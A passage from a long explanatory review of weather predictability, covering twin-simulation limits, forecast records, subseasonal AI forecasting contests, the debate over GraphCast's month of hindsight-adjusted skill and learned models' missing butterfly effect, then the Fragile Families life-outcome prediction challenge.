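Selz and colleagues found that the main cause of error growth changes at the same point. With today's errors, the differences between twins grow mainly through large-scale winds, and thunderstorms contribute very little. When errors are below a tenth of today's, heat from condensation in storm clouds becomes the main source of growth. According to *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024), a summary from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, even a severe thunderstorm hardly affects the reliability of a present-day forecast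 for the next few days. This fits Durran and Gingrich's conclusion that errors in the large pattern matter more in practice than errors in small eddies.

### Limits by region, scale and threshold

The experiments give predictability limits of 13, 14 to 15, and 17 days, partly because they define the limit differently. Judt measured the time until the error had saturated completely. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, measured the time until the error energy reached half its saturated value, which is about when a forecast stops being useful, and got 13 days. A run can keep some trace of its starting state for several days after that.

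Small weather features become unpredictable much sooner than large ones. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues with reduced starting errors, the errors in motions less than 200 km across saturated within three days, those in motions under 400 km within five, and those in motions under 1,000 km within ten. The two-week figure applies to the large highs and lows. A forecaster may know a week ahead that a storm system will cross France without knowing which towns will get its thunderstorms.

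Errors in Judt's runs also varied with region and height. The tropics had the smallest errors from the fifth day onward, probably because they lack the temperature contrast that drives storms farther from the equator. In the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, errors grew more slowly and had not saturated after 20 days.

The choice of what to compare can also change how predictable the weather appears. Seven and a half days into Judt's experiment, Typhoon Son-Tinh was in almost the same place in both twin simulations and looked much the same. But the usual method, which compares winds point by point, showed that the twins had lost nearly all resemblance at the scale of a typhoon's internal structure. A forecast that scored badly by this method would still have served a user who only needed to know where the typhoon was.

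### The assumption behind the twins

An estimate of the predictability horizon from twin simulations is only as accurate as the model, because both runs share its faults. If the model's storm clouds respond too sluggishly, errors will grow too slowly and the estimated horizon will be too long.

Charney's panel worked with an error-doubling time of five days. According to Judt, the doubling time fell steadily as models became more realistic and has settled at 1.2 to 1.7 days over the last two decades or so. Judt's own runs gave about 42 hours for errors in the large-scale pressure pattern. At that rate, errors double eight times in two weeks, growing 256-fold, compared with sevenfold at Charney's rate. The estimated horizon has stayed near two weeks because modern twins also start from much smaller errors, so sixty years of similar estimates should not be read as independent confirmation.

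Selz and colleagues tested one part of the assumption by removing the random element from their cloud formulas. With small starting errors, predictability then lasted 5–10% longer, or about a day. With today's starting errors, the change made no difference. This fault therefore probably has little effect on the practical horizon, but the intrinsic horizon depends on how a model handles clouds it cannot resolve.

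Zhang and colleagues expect better models to contain more fast-growing small-scale disturbances, which would make their estimate somewhat optimistic. Following Lorenz, they also allow that a process missing from present models could instead extend predictability. The agreement between their 9 km and 3 km models is encouraging because the models differ in their numerical methods and treatment of clouds. However, it comes from a single pair of ten-day runs, and neither model had reached saturation by the end.

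### Real forecasts since the 1980s

Forecast records avoid the assumption, because forecasters compare their predictions with the actual weather. The usual measure is the anomaly correlation, which shows how well the forecast departures from the climate average match the observed ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and meteorologists generally treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score. They calculate the correlation for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, because maps of that height show the large highs and lows clearly.

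According to Zhang and colleagues, ECMWF's forecasts were useful by this measure for about seven days in the late 1980s and about ten by 2019, a gain of one day per decade. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz gives a similar rate, with seven-day forecasts in 2024 as accurate as four-day forecasts 30 years earlier. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere used to be clearly worse because the region had too few weather stations, but satellites have almost removed the difference. Hurricane forecasters have done better still. In 2016 their average error for a storm's position five days ahead was smaller than their two-day error in 1990.

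About a quarter of the progress between 2002 and 2018 came from new observations, and the rest from better models and better use of the data. Forecasters can isolate the effect of observations by using one fixed model and method to "forecast" many past years, so that any improvement from year to year must come from the observations. Craig and Selz report that such forecasts gained 0.3 days between 2002 and 2018, while ECMWF's real forecasts gained 1.1 days.

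Craig and Selz also estimate how much forecasts could still gain from better models and from better starting states. ECMWF's forecasts reach their half-saturation mark after 7 days, which is lower than the ten days for pressure patterns because Craig and Selz measure winds. A perfect model with today's starting errors would reach it after 8.5 days, and a perfect model with a nearly perfect start after 13. On these figures, better models could add a day or two, and better starting states four to five.

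In their view, better methods could achieve most of the second gain from existing measurements, without new instruments. Forecasters build the starting state through data assimilation, which repeatedly corrects a short forecast with fresh observations. In present systems, an observation loses its influence after four or five days of these corrections, even though the atmosphere stays predictable for longer. If forecasts continued to improve by a day per decade, closing the whole gap would still take about 60 years.

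### Weeks three and four

Past the second week, forecasters predict averages over a week or more rather than the weather on a given day, and they give probabilities instead of a single value. Buizza and Leutbecher, who judged ensembles in this way, put the horizon at 16 to 23 days. Meteorologists have nicknamed the range from two to six weeks the "predictability desert". By then the atmosphere's starting state has mostly stopped affecting the weather, and slower influences such as ocean temperatures are only beginning to show.

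Since August 2025, ECMWF has run the AI Weather Quest, a public test of forecasts for this range. Teams must submit their forecasts before the weather happens, so they cannot tune their models to the outcome. Every week they forecast temperature, air pressure and precipitation for two periods, days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. Under ECMWF's rules, teams divide the globe into cells 1.5 degrees wide. For each cell, they give the probability that the week will fall into each fifth of the historical range. For temperature, these range from the coldest fifth of past weeks to the warmest. Climatology gives each fifth a probability of 20%.

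The scoring compares running totals. Take the forecast probability of the lowest fifth, then of the lowest two fifths, and so on, and subtract from each total what happened, which is 1 if the week fell within that range and 0 if it did not. Squaring these differences and adding them up gives the ranked probability score, or RPS, which is lower for better forecasts. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), which follows the Quest's conventions, then defines the skill score as

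RPSS = 1 − (sum of the forecast's RPS) / (sum of climatology's RPS)

A perfect forecast scores 1, climatology scores 0, and a forecast worse than climatology scores less than 0.

Useful forecasts can have very low scores on this scale. A forecaster who can always tell which way the odds lean, and correctly gives the fifths from coldest to warmest probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, would have a skill score of only about 0.08. Knowing that the warmest fifth is three times as likely as the coldest would still be useful to a power company or a farmer.

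*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reviews the competition's first six months, in which 42 teams took part. From September to November 2025, five models beat climatology, a forecast that ignores the current weather, at both lead times. From December to February, seven models did, each from a different team according to ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed*. *AI Weather Quest*, a page about the winning system, counts 37 teams in that season, so about four in five failed to do this. By the end of the first year, more than 45 teams had competed, and ECMWF reports that the number of models scoring above climatology had risen from one period to the next.

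MicroDuet, from a team that included Microsoft and several universities, won in both seasons. It uses machine learning to correct recurring errors in the forecasts of ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and does not simulate the atmosphere itself. According to the page on the winning system, this doubles the skill of the IFS forecasts after ECMWF's own routine corrections. The skill is still low, but MicroDuet works from the same simulations, so they must already have contained much of the missing skill, obscured by model error.

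Models that learn entirely from past data did less well. Talib and colleagues found that the best of them clearly beat the IFS only for precipitation.

One such learned model comes from ECMWF. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) adapted a learned model built for ordinary forecasts so that it could run for six weeks. The adapted version moves the atmosphere forward a day at a time instead of six hours, so it needs about 42 steps instead of nearly 240 and has fewer chances to accumulate errors. They tested it on the years 2007 to 2011, which they had kept out of the training data.

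Over weeks two to six, AIFS-SUBS was about as skilful as the IFS. It had smaller systematic errors and used about one two-hundredth of the energy per run, though it ran on a much coarser grid. From the third week on, the two models performed equally well for most variables in the Northern Hemisphere. In the tropics, AIFS-SUBS was notably worse at predicting temperature in weeks five and six. Its clearest success was with the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a belt of tropical cloud and rain that moves slowly eastwards around the equator. It gave useful forecasts of the oscillation's cloud pattern for eight days longer than the IFS did.

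By weeks five and six, even weekly or fortnightly averages are close to the predictability horizon in many places. *FengWu-W2S* (2024) describes another learned model, which correctly predicted whether temperatures in weeks three and four would be above or below normal over most of the globe. For weeks five and six, its probability forecasts over land were generally worse than climatology.

### How slow drivers make averages predictable

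Some parts of the climate system change much more slowly than the air. During an El Niño, the surface of the tropical Pacific is unusually warm for months. The warm water shifts the region where the heaviest tropical rain falls, and the heat released there alters the path of the jet stream over distant continents. While the water stays warm, it changes the odds of different kinds of weather each day, without determining the weather on any particular day. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes a passage in which Lorenz named El Niño among the most prominent things that forecasters can predict more than a month ahead.

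Averaging makes such a small shift visible. Suppose warm water in the Pacific raises the expected winter temperature somewhere by 1 °C, while the daily temperature varies with a standard deviation of 5 °C. A forecaster who knows about the warm water can say that any given day has a 58% chance of being warmer than normal. Over a 90-day winter, warm and cold spells partly cancel. If each spell lasts about five days, the winter contains about 18 independent spells, and the standard deviation of its average temperature is 5/√18, or about 1.2 °C. The chance that the winter as a whole will be warmer than normal is then 80%.

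This is Lorenz's predictability of the second kind, with the ocean as the outside condition. The ocean needs forecasting too, so seasonal predictions also have a horizon, but one months away instead of days.

Schloer and colleagues name several other slow influences that matter between two weeks and two months. Wet or dry soil affects temperatures for weeks. The Madden–Julian Oscillation changes the odds of tropical cyclones as it passes. In some winters, the winds high above the Arctic collapse within days during a sudden stratospheric warming, which can affect surface weather for weeks.

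These influences are intermittent, so forecast skill varies. A week-four forecast may be very useful during a strong El Niño or after a stratospheric warming but useless in a quiet month, a difference that is lost in an average score over all weeks. These events are also rare, which makes the models hard to test, so Schloer and colleagues had to set aside five years for testing, whereas a single year is enough to test a ten-day forecast model fairly.

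### When models understate what is predictable

In some seasonal forecasts, the ensemble average matches real winters better than it matches individual runs of the model that produced it. Climate scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox. A model's success at predicting its own twin would seem to be an upper bound on its success with the real world, where the model's errors also reduce its accuracy. The best-known case is the North Atlantic Oscillation, a see-saw in air pressure between Iceland and the Azores that affects whether northern Europe has a mild or cold winter.

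The most likely explanation is that the models respond to the slow drivers in the right direction but too weakly. Suppose the drivers account for 36% of the variation between real winters but only 4% of the variation between winters in the model, and the rest is chance. A single run is nearly all noise, and its correlation with the real winters is only 0.12. Averaging runs reduces the noise and keeps the shared response, so the correlation with the real winters rises to 0.42 with 24 runs and 0.54 with 100. The correlation between the average of those 100 runs and one further run of the model is only 0.18.

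A forecaster who relied on twin experiments with this model would conclude that winters are almost unpredictable, although the model can predict real winters moderately well. A simulator with this fault would make the difference between two plans look smaller than it is. The simulator might still rank the plans correctly, but only after a great many runs.

One weakness of the evidence is the small number of winters. A correlation of 0.6 over 20 winters is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8, so some of the apparent paradox in any one record could be luck. The paradox also concerns seasonal averages, and it gives no reason to think that the two-week limit for daily weather is too short. That limit is based on how fast individual storms diverge in twin simulations, and a weak response to the ocean has little bearing on that rate.

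## Learned weather models and the dispute over the two-week limit

A simulator can also make the weather look more predictable than it is. Some meteorologists think learned weather models do this. These models are neural networks trained on past weather to predict the atmosphere step by step, and the best of them forecast at least as well as physics-based models up to about ten days ahead. In 2026, two researchers used one to make forecasts that stayed useful for almost a month, about twice the supposed two-week limit. The dispute is about whether their result reveals something about the atmosphere or only about the network.

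### Adjusting the start by gradient

The network was a small version of GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, with 36.7 million adjustable numbers called parameters. It was trained on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model). In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. The computer measures the prediction's error against ERA5 and calculates the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. To make a forecast, the trained model uses its own output as its next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

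The computer finds the gradient by tracing the error backwards through every calculation that led to it. With the parameters held fixed, it can trace the error all the way back to the starting state. The result shows, for each of the 10.8 million numbers in the input, whether a slightly higher value at the start would have improved the forecast days later. Each adjustment follows the rule

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η ∂L/∂xᵢ

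where xᵢ is the starting state after i adjustments, L is the error of the whole forecast, and η sets the size of the step. Physics-based forecasting has long had a similar tool, the adjoint model, but a learned model does the job much faster.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington applied this rule to 732 starting states, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they ran GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 state, compared the forecast with ERA5 every six hours, calculated the gradient of the error and adjusted the starting state. After 100 rounds, they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued from the adjusted state. They repeated this until the forecast reached 14 days, using fewer rounds for the longest forecasts. They lengthened it gradually because the error of a long forecast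 depends on its starting state in such a complicated way that a direct search tends to get stuck.

They extended the search to 32 days for 61 start dates, one every sixth day of the year. Each search took about four hours on a powerful graphics processor. Longer forecasts require ever finer adjustments, so the search also needed double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits instead of seven.

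At ten days, forecasts from the 732 adjusted starts had on average 86% less squared error than forecasts from the original ones. The reductions ranged from 77% to 91%. In the 61 longer cases, the error on day 15 with adjustment was about the same as the error on day 5 without it. The anomaly correlation for the 500-hectopascal height stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5, compared with about day 10 for ECMWF's ordinary forecasts. It remained significantly better than that of the unadjusted forecasts until day 33.

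A forecast can reduce its squared error by blurring towards the average, but Vonich and Hakim found that their adjusted forecasts kept about as much variation as the real weather for most variables. The gains also did not depend on ERA5, since they were much the same in 12 cases where Vonich and Hakim replaced it with MERRA-2, a separate reanalysis.

The method needs the weather for the whole of March to adjust the initial conditions for 1 March, so none of these were forecasts in the ordinary sense. The result shows that GraphCast can forecast skilfully for a month from some initial conditions, but, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge, it offers no way to find those conditions on 1 March.

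Finding the right adjustments in time looks very hard. The adjustments for one day soon stop resembling those for later days. For temperature and wind, the correlation falls to about a third within a day and a half. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduces the error by only 1–2%.

The adjustments are about as large as the usual errors in a starting state, but they have to be very precise. In twin runs of GraphCast, small errors shrink for the first few days and then double about once a day. Over 27 days that leaves about 24 doublings, which multiply an error by about 17 million. The fastest-growing part of the initial error would therefore have to be millions of times smaller than the largest tolerable forecast error. No instrument can measure the starting state that precisely, but a search can find adjustments that precise because it uses data on the weather that followed.

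### A better start or a hidden correction

If the adjusted starts are closer to the true state of the atmosphere, they should improve other models' forecasts too. Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design and a finer grid, from all 732. At four days, when its improvement was largest, the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, though some of the Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse.

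The comparison slightly disadvantaged the adjusted starts, because Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two starting moments and has no input for vertical wind or rain, so it received about half of the adjusted information. Even so, the gap suggests that much of each adjustment compensates for GraphCast's own faults. In an earlier test on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, the same researchers had found similar gains in both models and concluded that model error played little part, but the larger sample overturned that conclusion.

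A less charitable explanation is that Vonich and Hakim may merely have steered GraphCast towards the weather that happened. Tiny, well-chosen changes to the input can make a neural network produce almost any output. Altering a single pixel, for example, may change an image classifier's label. Weather networks have this weakness too. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) used small, smooth and local changes to a learned weather model's starting state to steer it towards forecasts they had chosen in advance. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) made GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, forecast hurricanes and heatwaves that were not coming. They changed less than 0.1% of the observations, by amounts that looked like ordinary measurement noise.

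They reply that such attacks try to increase a model's error, whereas their own search reduces it. This is unconvincing, because an attack with a chosen target also reduces an error, the distance to that target. They argue more convincingly that GraphCast does not follow just any sequence, because the error would not fall below a certain level even with ten times as many rounds. The average adjustment also makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements independently suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But the average adjustment accounts for only 1–2% of the error, so its plausibility is weak evidence about the other 98%.

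In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, published in November 2026, Vonich and Hakim kept the initial conditions fixed and adjusted the GraphCast model instead, for 36 dates in 2017. They used low-rank adaptation, a technique from language models that adds a small correction to the network's parameters. The correction had about 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of one percent of GraphCast's total, and reduced the ten-day error by 86%. Averaged over all ten days, the error fell by 79% when they adjusted the initial conditions, 76% when they adjusted the model, and 80% when they adjusted both. A large improvement therefore cannot show whether the initial conditions or the model caused the error.

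They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The search could change the starting conditions only when the change improved both models' forecasts. If a change improved only GraphCast's forecasts, the search corrected GraphCast's parameters instead. Under this rule, GraphCast's gain from the new starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. With the parameter correction included, GraphCast's gain was 75%.

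So well over half of the original gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. This estimate is rough because the two corrections work only together. On its own, the parameter correction improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse by the fifth. Part of the remaining 31% may also be spurious, since both models learned from ERA5 and may share errors that the check cannot detect.

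Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that a month of skill points to a longer intrinsic horizon. They ask where "meaningful shadowing" (staying close to the real weather) ends and overfitting begins, but their study does not answer the question.

### Where small errors grow too slowly

GraphCast might also lack the rapid error growth in storm clouds that limits predictability in physics-based models. A model without this error growth could follow the weather from accurate enough initial conditions for as long as its numerical precision allowed.

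Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), looked for this growth in six learned models and compared them with ICON, the German Weather Service's physics-based model. They ran each model five times from 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America, using initial conditions that differed by a thousandth of ECMWF's real uncertainty.

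Selz and Craig checked for six signs of the butterfly effect. Tiny errors should grow much faster than large ones. The tiny errors should grow where it is raining, in a different pattern from the errors of an ordinary forecast, and appear first at the smallest scales the model can represent. Air flowing out of storms, rather than the rotating winds around highs and lows, should spread them. Shrinking the starting error should eventually stop extending the forecast.

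ICON showed all six. On a 2.5 km grid, its error energy grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. It behaved broadly the same way on an 80 km grid, which made it about as blurred as most of the learned models, so blurring alone cannot explain what the learned models did.

None of the learned models showed all six signs. To test for the sixth, Selz and Craig ran 45-day simulations with each model, starting from errors of ten different sizes, and measured how long the error energy took to reach a quarter of its saturated value. They used coarser versions of ICON for this test because the 2.5 km grid would have required too much computation.

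| Model | Horizon on a graphics processor | Horizon on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| ICON (physics-based) | not run | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather | no limit | no limit |
| Aurora | no limit | not run |
| FourCastNet | slight sign of a limit | no limit |
| NeuralGCM | about 17 days | no limit |
| GraphCast | about 15 days | about 17 days |
| GenCast | slight sign of a limit | not run |

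"No limit" means that each tenfold cut in the starting error added about the same number of days to the horizon, as the horizon formula predicts, down to the smallest error tested. In the learned models that did show a limit, the early errors were noise spread evenly over the map, unrelated to rain. That limit disappears on another processor, so it cannot be a property of the atmosphere. The likely source is rounding. Graphics processors often round numbers more coarsely to save time, and the rounding errors were larger than the tiny differences under test.

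This changes the interpretation of the 27.5-day figure. GraphCast's limit of 15 to 17 days seems to come largely from rounding, and Vonich and Hakim got past two weeks by switching to higher-precision arithmetic, as one would expect with a model in which more digits always extend the forecast.

The experiment used one starting date and tested whether learned models behave like physics-based ones, which can also be wrong. Its results are no reason to distrust learned models' forecasts for next week, because errors grew at the same rate in every model after about two days. The errors in today's starting states are also so large that the early growth missing from learned models hardly affects a forecast.

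Newer models produce an ensemble by adding random numbers inside the network, and are trained to give it a realistic spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using five-day forecasts starting on the same date in June 2021. In all four, the errors moved towards larger scales as they should. At scales of 4,000 km and above, the spread grew realistically.

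The fast early error growth at small scales was harder to find. At 400 km, three of the four models began with errors already near their maximum, so no growth could be observed. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth of that error energy and should have caught up quickly, but did not. The case against this newer kind of model therefore depends mostly on NeuralGCM, which has the coarsest grid of the four. The other three instead failed to pass energy from small scales to large ones as the physics-based ensemble did.

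### Coarse data and forecasts of the past

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces both the missing butterfly effect and the surprising skill of learned models to coarse training data. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km, and learned models usually use it at intervals of 6 to 24 hours. Most of what happens inside a storm cloud is too small or too brief to appear in the data. A network trained on such data can learn how storms affect the large-scale weather on average without learning how they amplify errors.

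They tested this on a system simple enough to record completely. The two-scale Lorenz 96 model has eight slow variables X, arranged in a ring like regions around a line of latitude, and 32 fast variables Y attached to each. With their settings, each slow variable follows

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (the sum of its 32 Ys)

The product represents transport by the wind, −Xᵢ represents friction, and 20 is a steady push. The fast variables represent storm clouds and obey a similar equation on a time scale about ten times shorter. Exact solutions of the system show the butterfly effect.

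Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained separate networks of the same design on different amounts of this record. One was trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth time step. It forecast them well, and its errors grew at the same steady rate however small they were at the start. Its Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about an eighth of the true value. Another was trained on all 264 variables at every step. It reproduced something very like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. It had also learned the fast variables, and its small errors grew at the fast variables' rate.

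Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks on the coarse data to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's, and called the results backcasts. These ought to fail almost at once. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences over time, so a backward calculation must magnify them. In a cooling metal bar, for example, a temperature ripple of wavenumber k fades in proportion to e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how well the metal conducts heat. In the backward calculation, it grows as e^(κk²t), so the shortest ripples grow fastest. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues solved the Lorenz 96 equations backwards, the solution blew up at once.

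A network trained on ERA5 kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 6.5 days when backcasting the real weather (predicting earlier states from later ones), compared with 9.1 days when forecasting. Backcasting like this is practically impossible with the full physics of the atmosphere, so the network cannot have learned that physics. It has learned a smoother system in which time is much closer to reversible. In Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, backcasting worked with the coarsest data but failed with the complete data.

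Nobody has a complete record of the real atmosphere, but Pangu-Weather allowed a partial test because its developers released four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version continuously. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, small errors began to grow faster than large ones, spreading from small to larger scales. The useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0 days.

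Part of this fall may simply come from taking more steps, since errors can build up at each one. A ten-day forecast takes 10 steps with the 24-hour version and 240 with the one-hour version. The one-hour version also behaved unphysically near the poles, and its fastest error growth did not always occur where it was raining. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this version shows the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 networks are better evidence, because some of them differed only in whether they had access to the fast variables.

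Selz and Craig also blame the training data, but for its errors. Reanalyses contain errors about a thousand times larger than the initial differences they tested, so a network cannot learn from reanalyses what happens to smaller errors. It learns to predict the average outcome over that uncertainty, and this average hardly changes when the initial state changes slightly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that their Lorenz 96 data contained no such errors, yet the butterfly effect still disappeared when they coarsened the data. Their explanation is clearly better for that system. Both causes could affect models of the real atmosphere, since ERA5 is both coarse and inaccurate.

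### A good forecast record and a wrong horizon

The usual way to decide whether to trust a simulator is to compare its past forecasts with what happened. Pangu-Weather passes that test for about nine days. But a planner who used twin runs of Pangu-Weather to find out how far ahead the weather is predictable in principle would wrongly conclude that there is no limit. The coarse data may cause both the good forecasts and this error.

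Past forecasts cannot reveal this mistake, because the missing error growth matters only when starting errors are much smaller than today's. In Pangu-Weather, cutting starting errors a thousandfold would add three times as many days to the forecast as cutting them tenfold. In ICON, most of the gain comes from the first tenfold cut. A weather service that used Pangu-Weather to decide how much to spend on better instruments could therefore spend heavily on the remaining hundredfold cut and gain very little.

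The same fault affects comparisons between plans. If a plan changes the simulated weather slightly, say by altering the heating over one region, the small-scale effects of that change will grow too slowly in a learned model. Runs with and without the plan will stay similar for too long, and the difference between them will look like a clear result of the plan when, in the real atmosphere, chance variation would already have obscured it.

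Even agreement between several learned models is weak evidence when they were all trained on ERA5. A planner needs to test separately how errors grow in the simulator, using starting differences that vary widely in size and running it on more than one kind of processor.

### Two readings of the 27.5 days

On the optimistic reading, the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for a month, and forecasts of them fail sooner because they start from inaccurate large-scale conditions. Vonich and Hakim suggested in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* that errors in small eddies may affect the large patterns only weakly, in which case learned models would lose little by leaving the eddies out. Durran and Gingrich's finding that large-scale errors cause most of the forecast error fits this view, at least for today's forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not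 take this side, but they also warn against treating physics-based models as the truth, since learned models "might be learning, and forecasting, weather differently".

Garg and colleagues offer a theorem to support their view that the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, and that slow patterns such as planetary waves have a longer limit. The horizon for a set of patterns is the amount of information about them in the initial state, divided by the rate at which chaos destroys that information. But the theorem proves only that this horizon is at least as long as the one for the complete state, not how much longer it is. In the physics-based twin experiments, even the planetary waves were unpredictable after two to three weeks.

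The sceptical reading is that GraphCast is a smoother world than ours, and that a search with hindsight can fit its path to the weather. A calculation with one variable shows how this could happen even if the weather were partly random. Suppose the gap between model and weather doubles every day, and that each day the weather also receives a small random kick that the model lacks. If eₙ is the gap on day n and kₙ is that day's kick, then

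eₙ₊₁ = 2eₙ + kₙ₊₁

A forecaster who starts with no gap at all will typically be wrong by several hundred times the size of a kick after ten days. But someone who already knows the kicks up to day N can start with the gap

e₀ = −(k₁/2 + k₂/4 + … + k_N/2ᴺ)

From that start, the gap stays smaller than the largest kick until day N, however distant day N is. The adjustment is no larger than a kick, and it works because it encodes the future kicks. Those kicks are random, so nobody could have found the adjustment beforehand.

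The atmosphere has millions of variables, so the cancellation cannot be this neat. Vonich and Hakim cite earlier work showing that model error limits how long a model can stay close to the truth, whatever its starting state. Still, the calculation undermines the inference that the atmosphere is predictable for a month because some starting state gives a month of skill. Together with the poor transfer to Pangu-Weather, it makes the sceptical reading the more likely one at present. It does not show that the intrinsic horizon is two weeks, and the evidence for that still comes from physics-based models.

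Real forecasts could settle whether the two-week limit holds in practice. Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, reports a model said to challenge 50 years of chaos theory. To show that the limit can be beaten, a model would have to predict individual days beyond the third week, before they happen, and do so consistently better than climatology. Good forecasts of weekly averages six weeks ahead would be valuable, but they are compatible with a two-week limit for daily weather.

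Other tests could show whether the adjusted starts are closer to the truth. If they are, they should agree better with observations that ERA5 did not use and improve forecasts in a physics-based model with a grid fine enough for storm clouds. Garg and colleagues' theorem predicts that the search will also find a month of skill in learned models of other designs. But success there would be weaker evidence, because those models would probably have learned from the same coarse data.

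The most direct check would be to repeat the experiment on simulated weather. Researchers could train a copy of GraphCast on the output of a physics-based model with a known horizon of about two weeks, then use hindsight to adjust its initial conditions in the same way. If the copy could also forecast the simulated weather 27 days ahead, the original result would not be evidence about the real atmosphere's horizon. If its forecasts failed after about two weeks, it would be much harder to dismiss the view that the real atmosphere is predictable beyond that limit.

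## Prediction challenges on individual lives

Meteorologists can measure how predictable the weather is by running a simulated atmosphere twice, from slightly different starting conditions, and watching how quickly the runs drift apart. Nobody has equations for a human life, so social scientists get their best evidence on how predictable lives are from contests in which many teams try to predict what happened to the same people.

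These contests follow the common task method, which social scientists borrowed from machine learning. An organiser gives every team the same data and asks them to predict the same outcomes, but withholds those outcomes for some of the people. Teams can use any technique. The organiser then scores all the predictions against the withheld outcomes with a single error measure.

Prediction challenges hide the outcomes from the teams, so the teams can't fit their predictions with hindsight. That kind of fitting makes GraphCast's month of forecast skill hard to interpret. A model that has only memorised its training data will do badly on people it has never seen. If every team does badly, one researcher's choice of method is unlikely to be the reason. But because all the teams use the same data, the challenge can't show whether better data would have helped.

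### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known contest is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used a long-running study of children born around 2000 in large American cities, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed parents, questioned teachers, tested the children's vocabulary and recorded the condition of the homes. When the Challenge opened in March 2017, they had collected the age-15 data but not yet released it, so no team could look up the answers.

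Teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine, and the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. They had to predict the outcomes for the rest. The six outcomes were the child's grade average, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, eviction, the main caregiver losing a job, and the caregiver taking job training. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

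The score was R², calculated on the hidden families:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

The baseline is the average for the training families, which serves the same purpose as climatology in weather forecasting. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts no better than the average scores 0.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² of any team |
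|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.23 |
| Grade average | 0.19 |
| Grit | 0.06 |
| Eviction | 0.05 |
| Job training | 0.05 |
| Layoff | 0.03 |

Because R² uses squared errors, even these values make the predictions seem more accurate than they were. At 0.23, the typical error is only 12% smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone. At 0.03, it is 1.5% smaller. The task was also easier than a real forecast, because the teams could learn from the age-15 outcomes of half the families, which a planner looking six years ahead would not have.

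Salganik and colleagues compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables that an expert had picked. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. With thousands of extra variables and much more elaborate methods, the winners did only slightly better than this benchmark, and many of the other entries did worse.

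For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the real answers, and combining entries hardly improved the predictions. All the teams predicted many of the families well and missed the same few. The size of an error therefore depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method.

The largest errors in the Challenge fell on households where an event such as eviction happened and on children with unusually high or low grades. Much of this pattern is arithmetic and does not show that those families led unusually unpredictable lives. Suppose 5% of households are evicted and every model, with little information about which ones, gives every household a 5% risk. The squared error is then 0.0025 for a household that keeps its home and 0.9025 for one that loses it, 361 times as much, although the models have equally little information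 about both. The results better support the conclusion that 160 teams with very different methods found about the same amount of usable information in the data.

### Forty families and two kinds of error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) to find out what the models had missed. They focused on grades and chose many children who had done much better or worse than the winning model predicted. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

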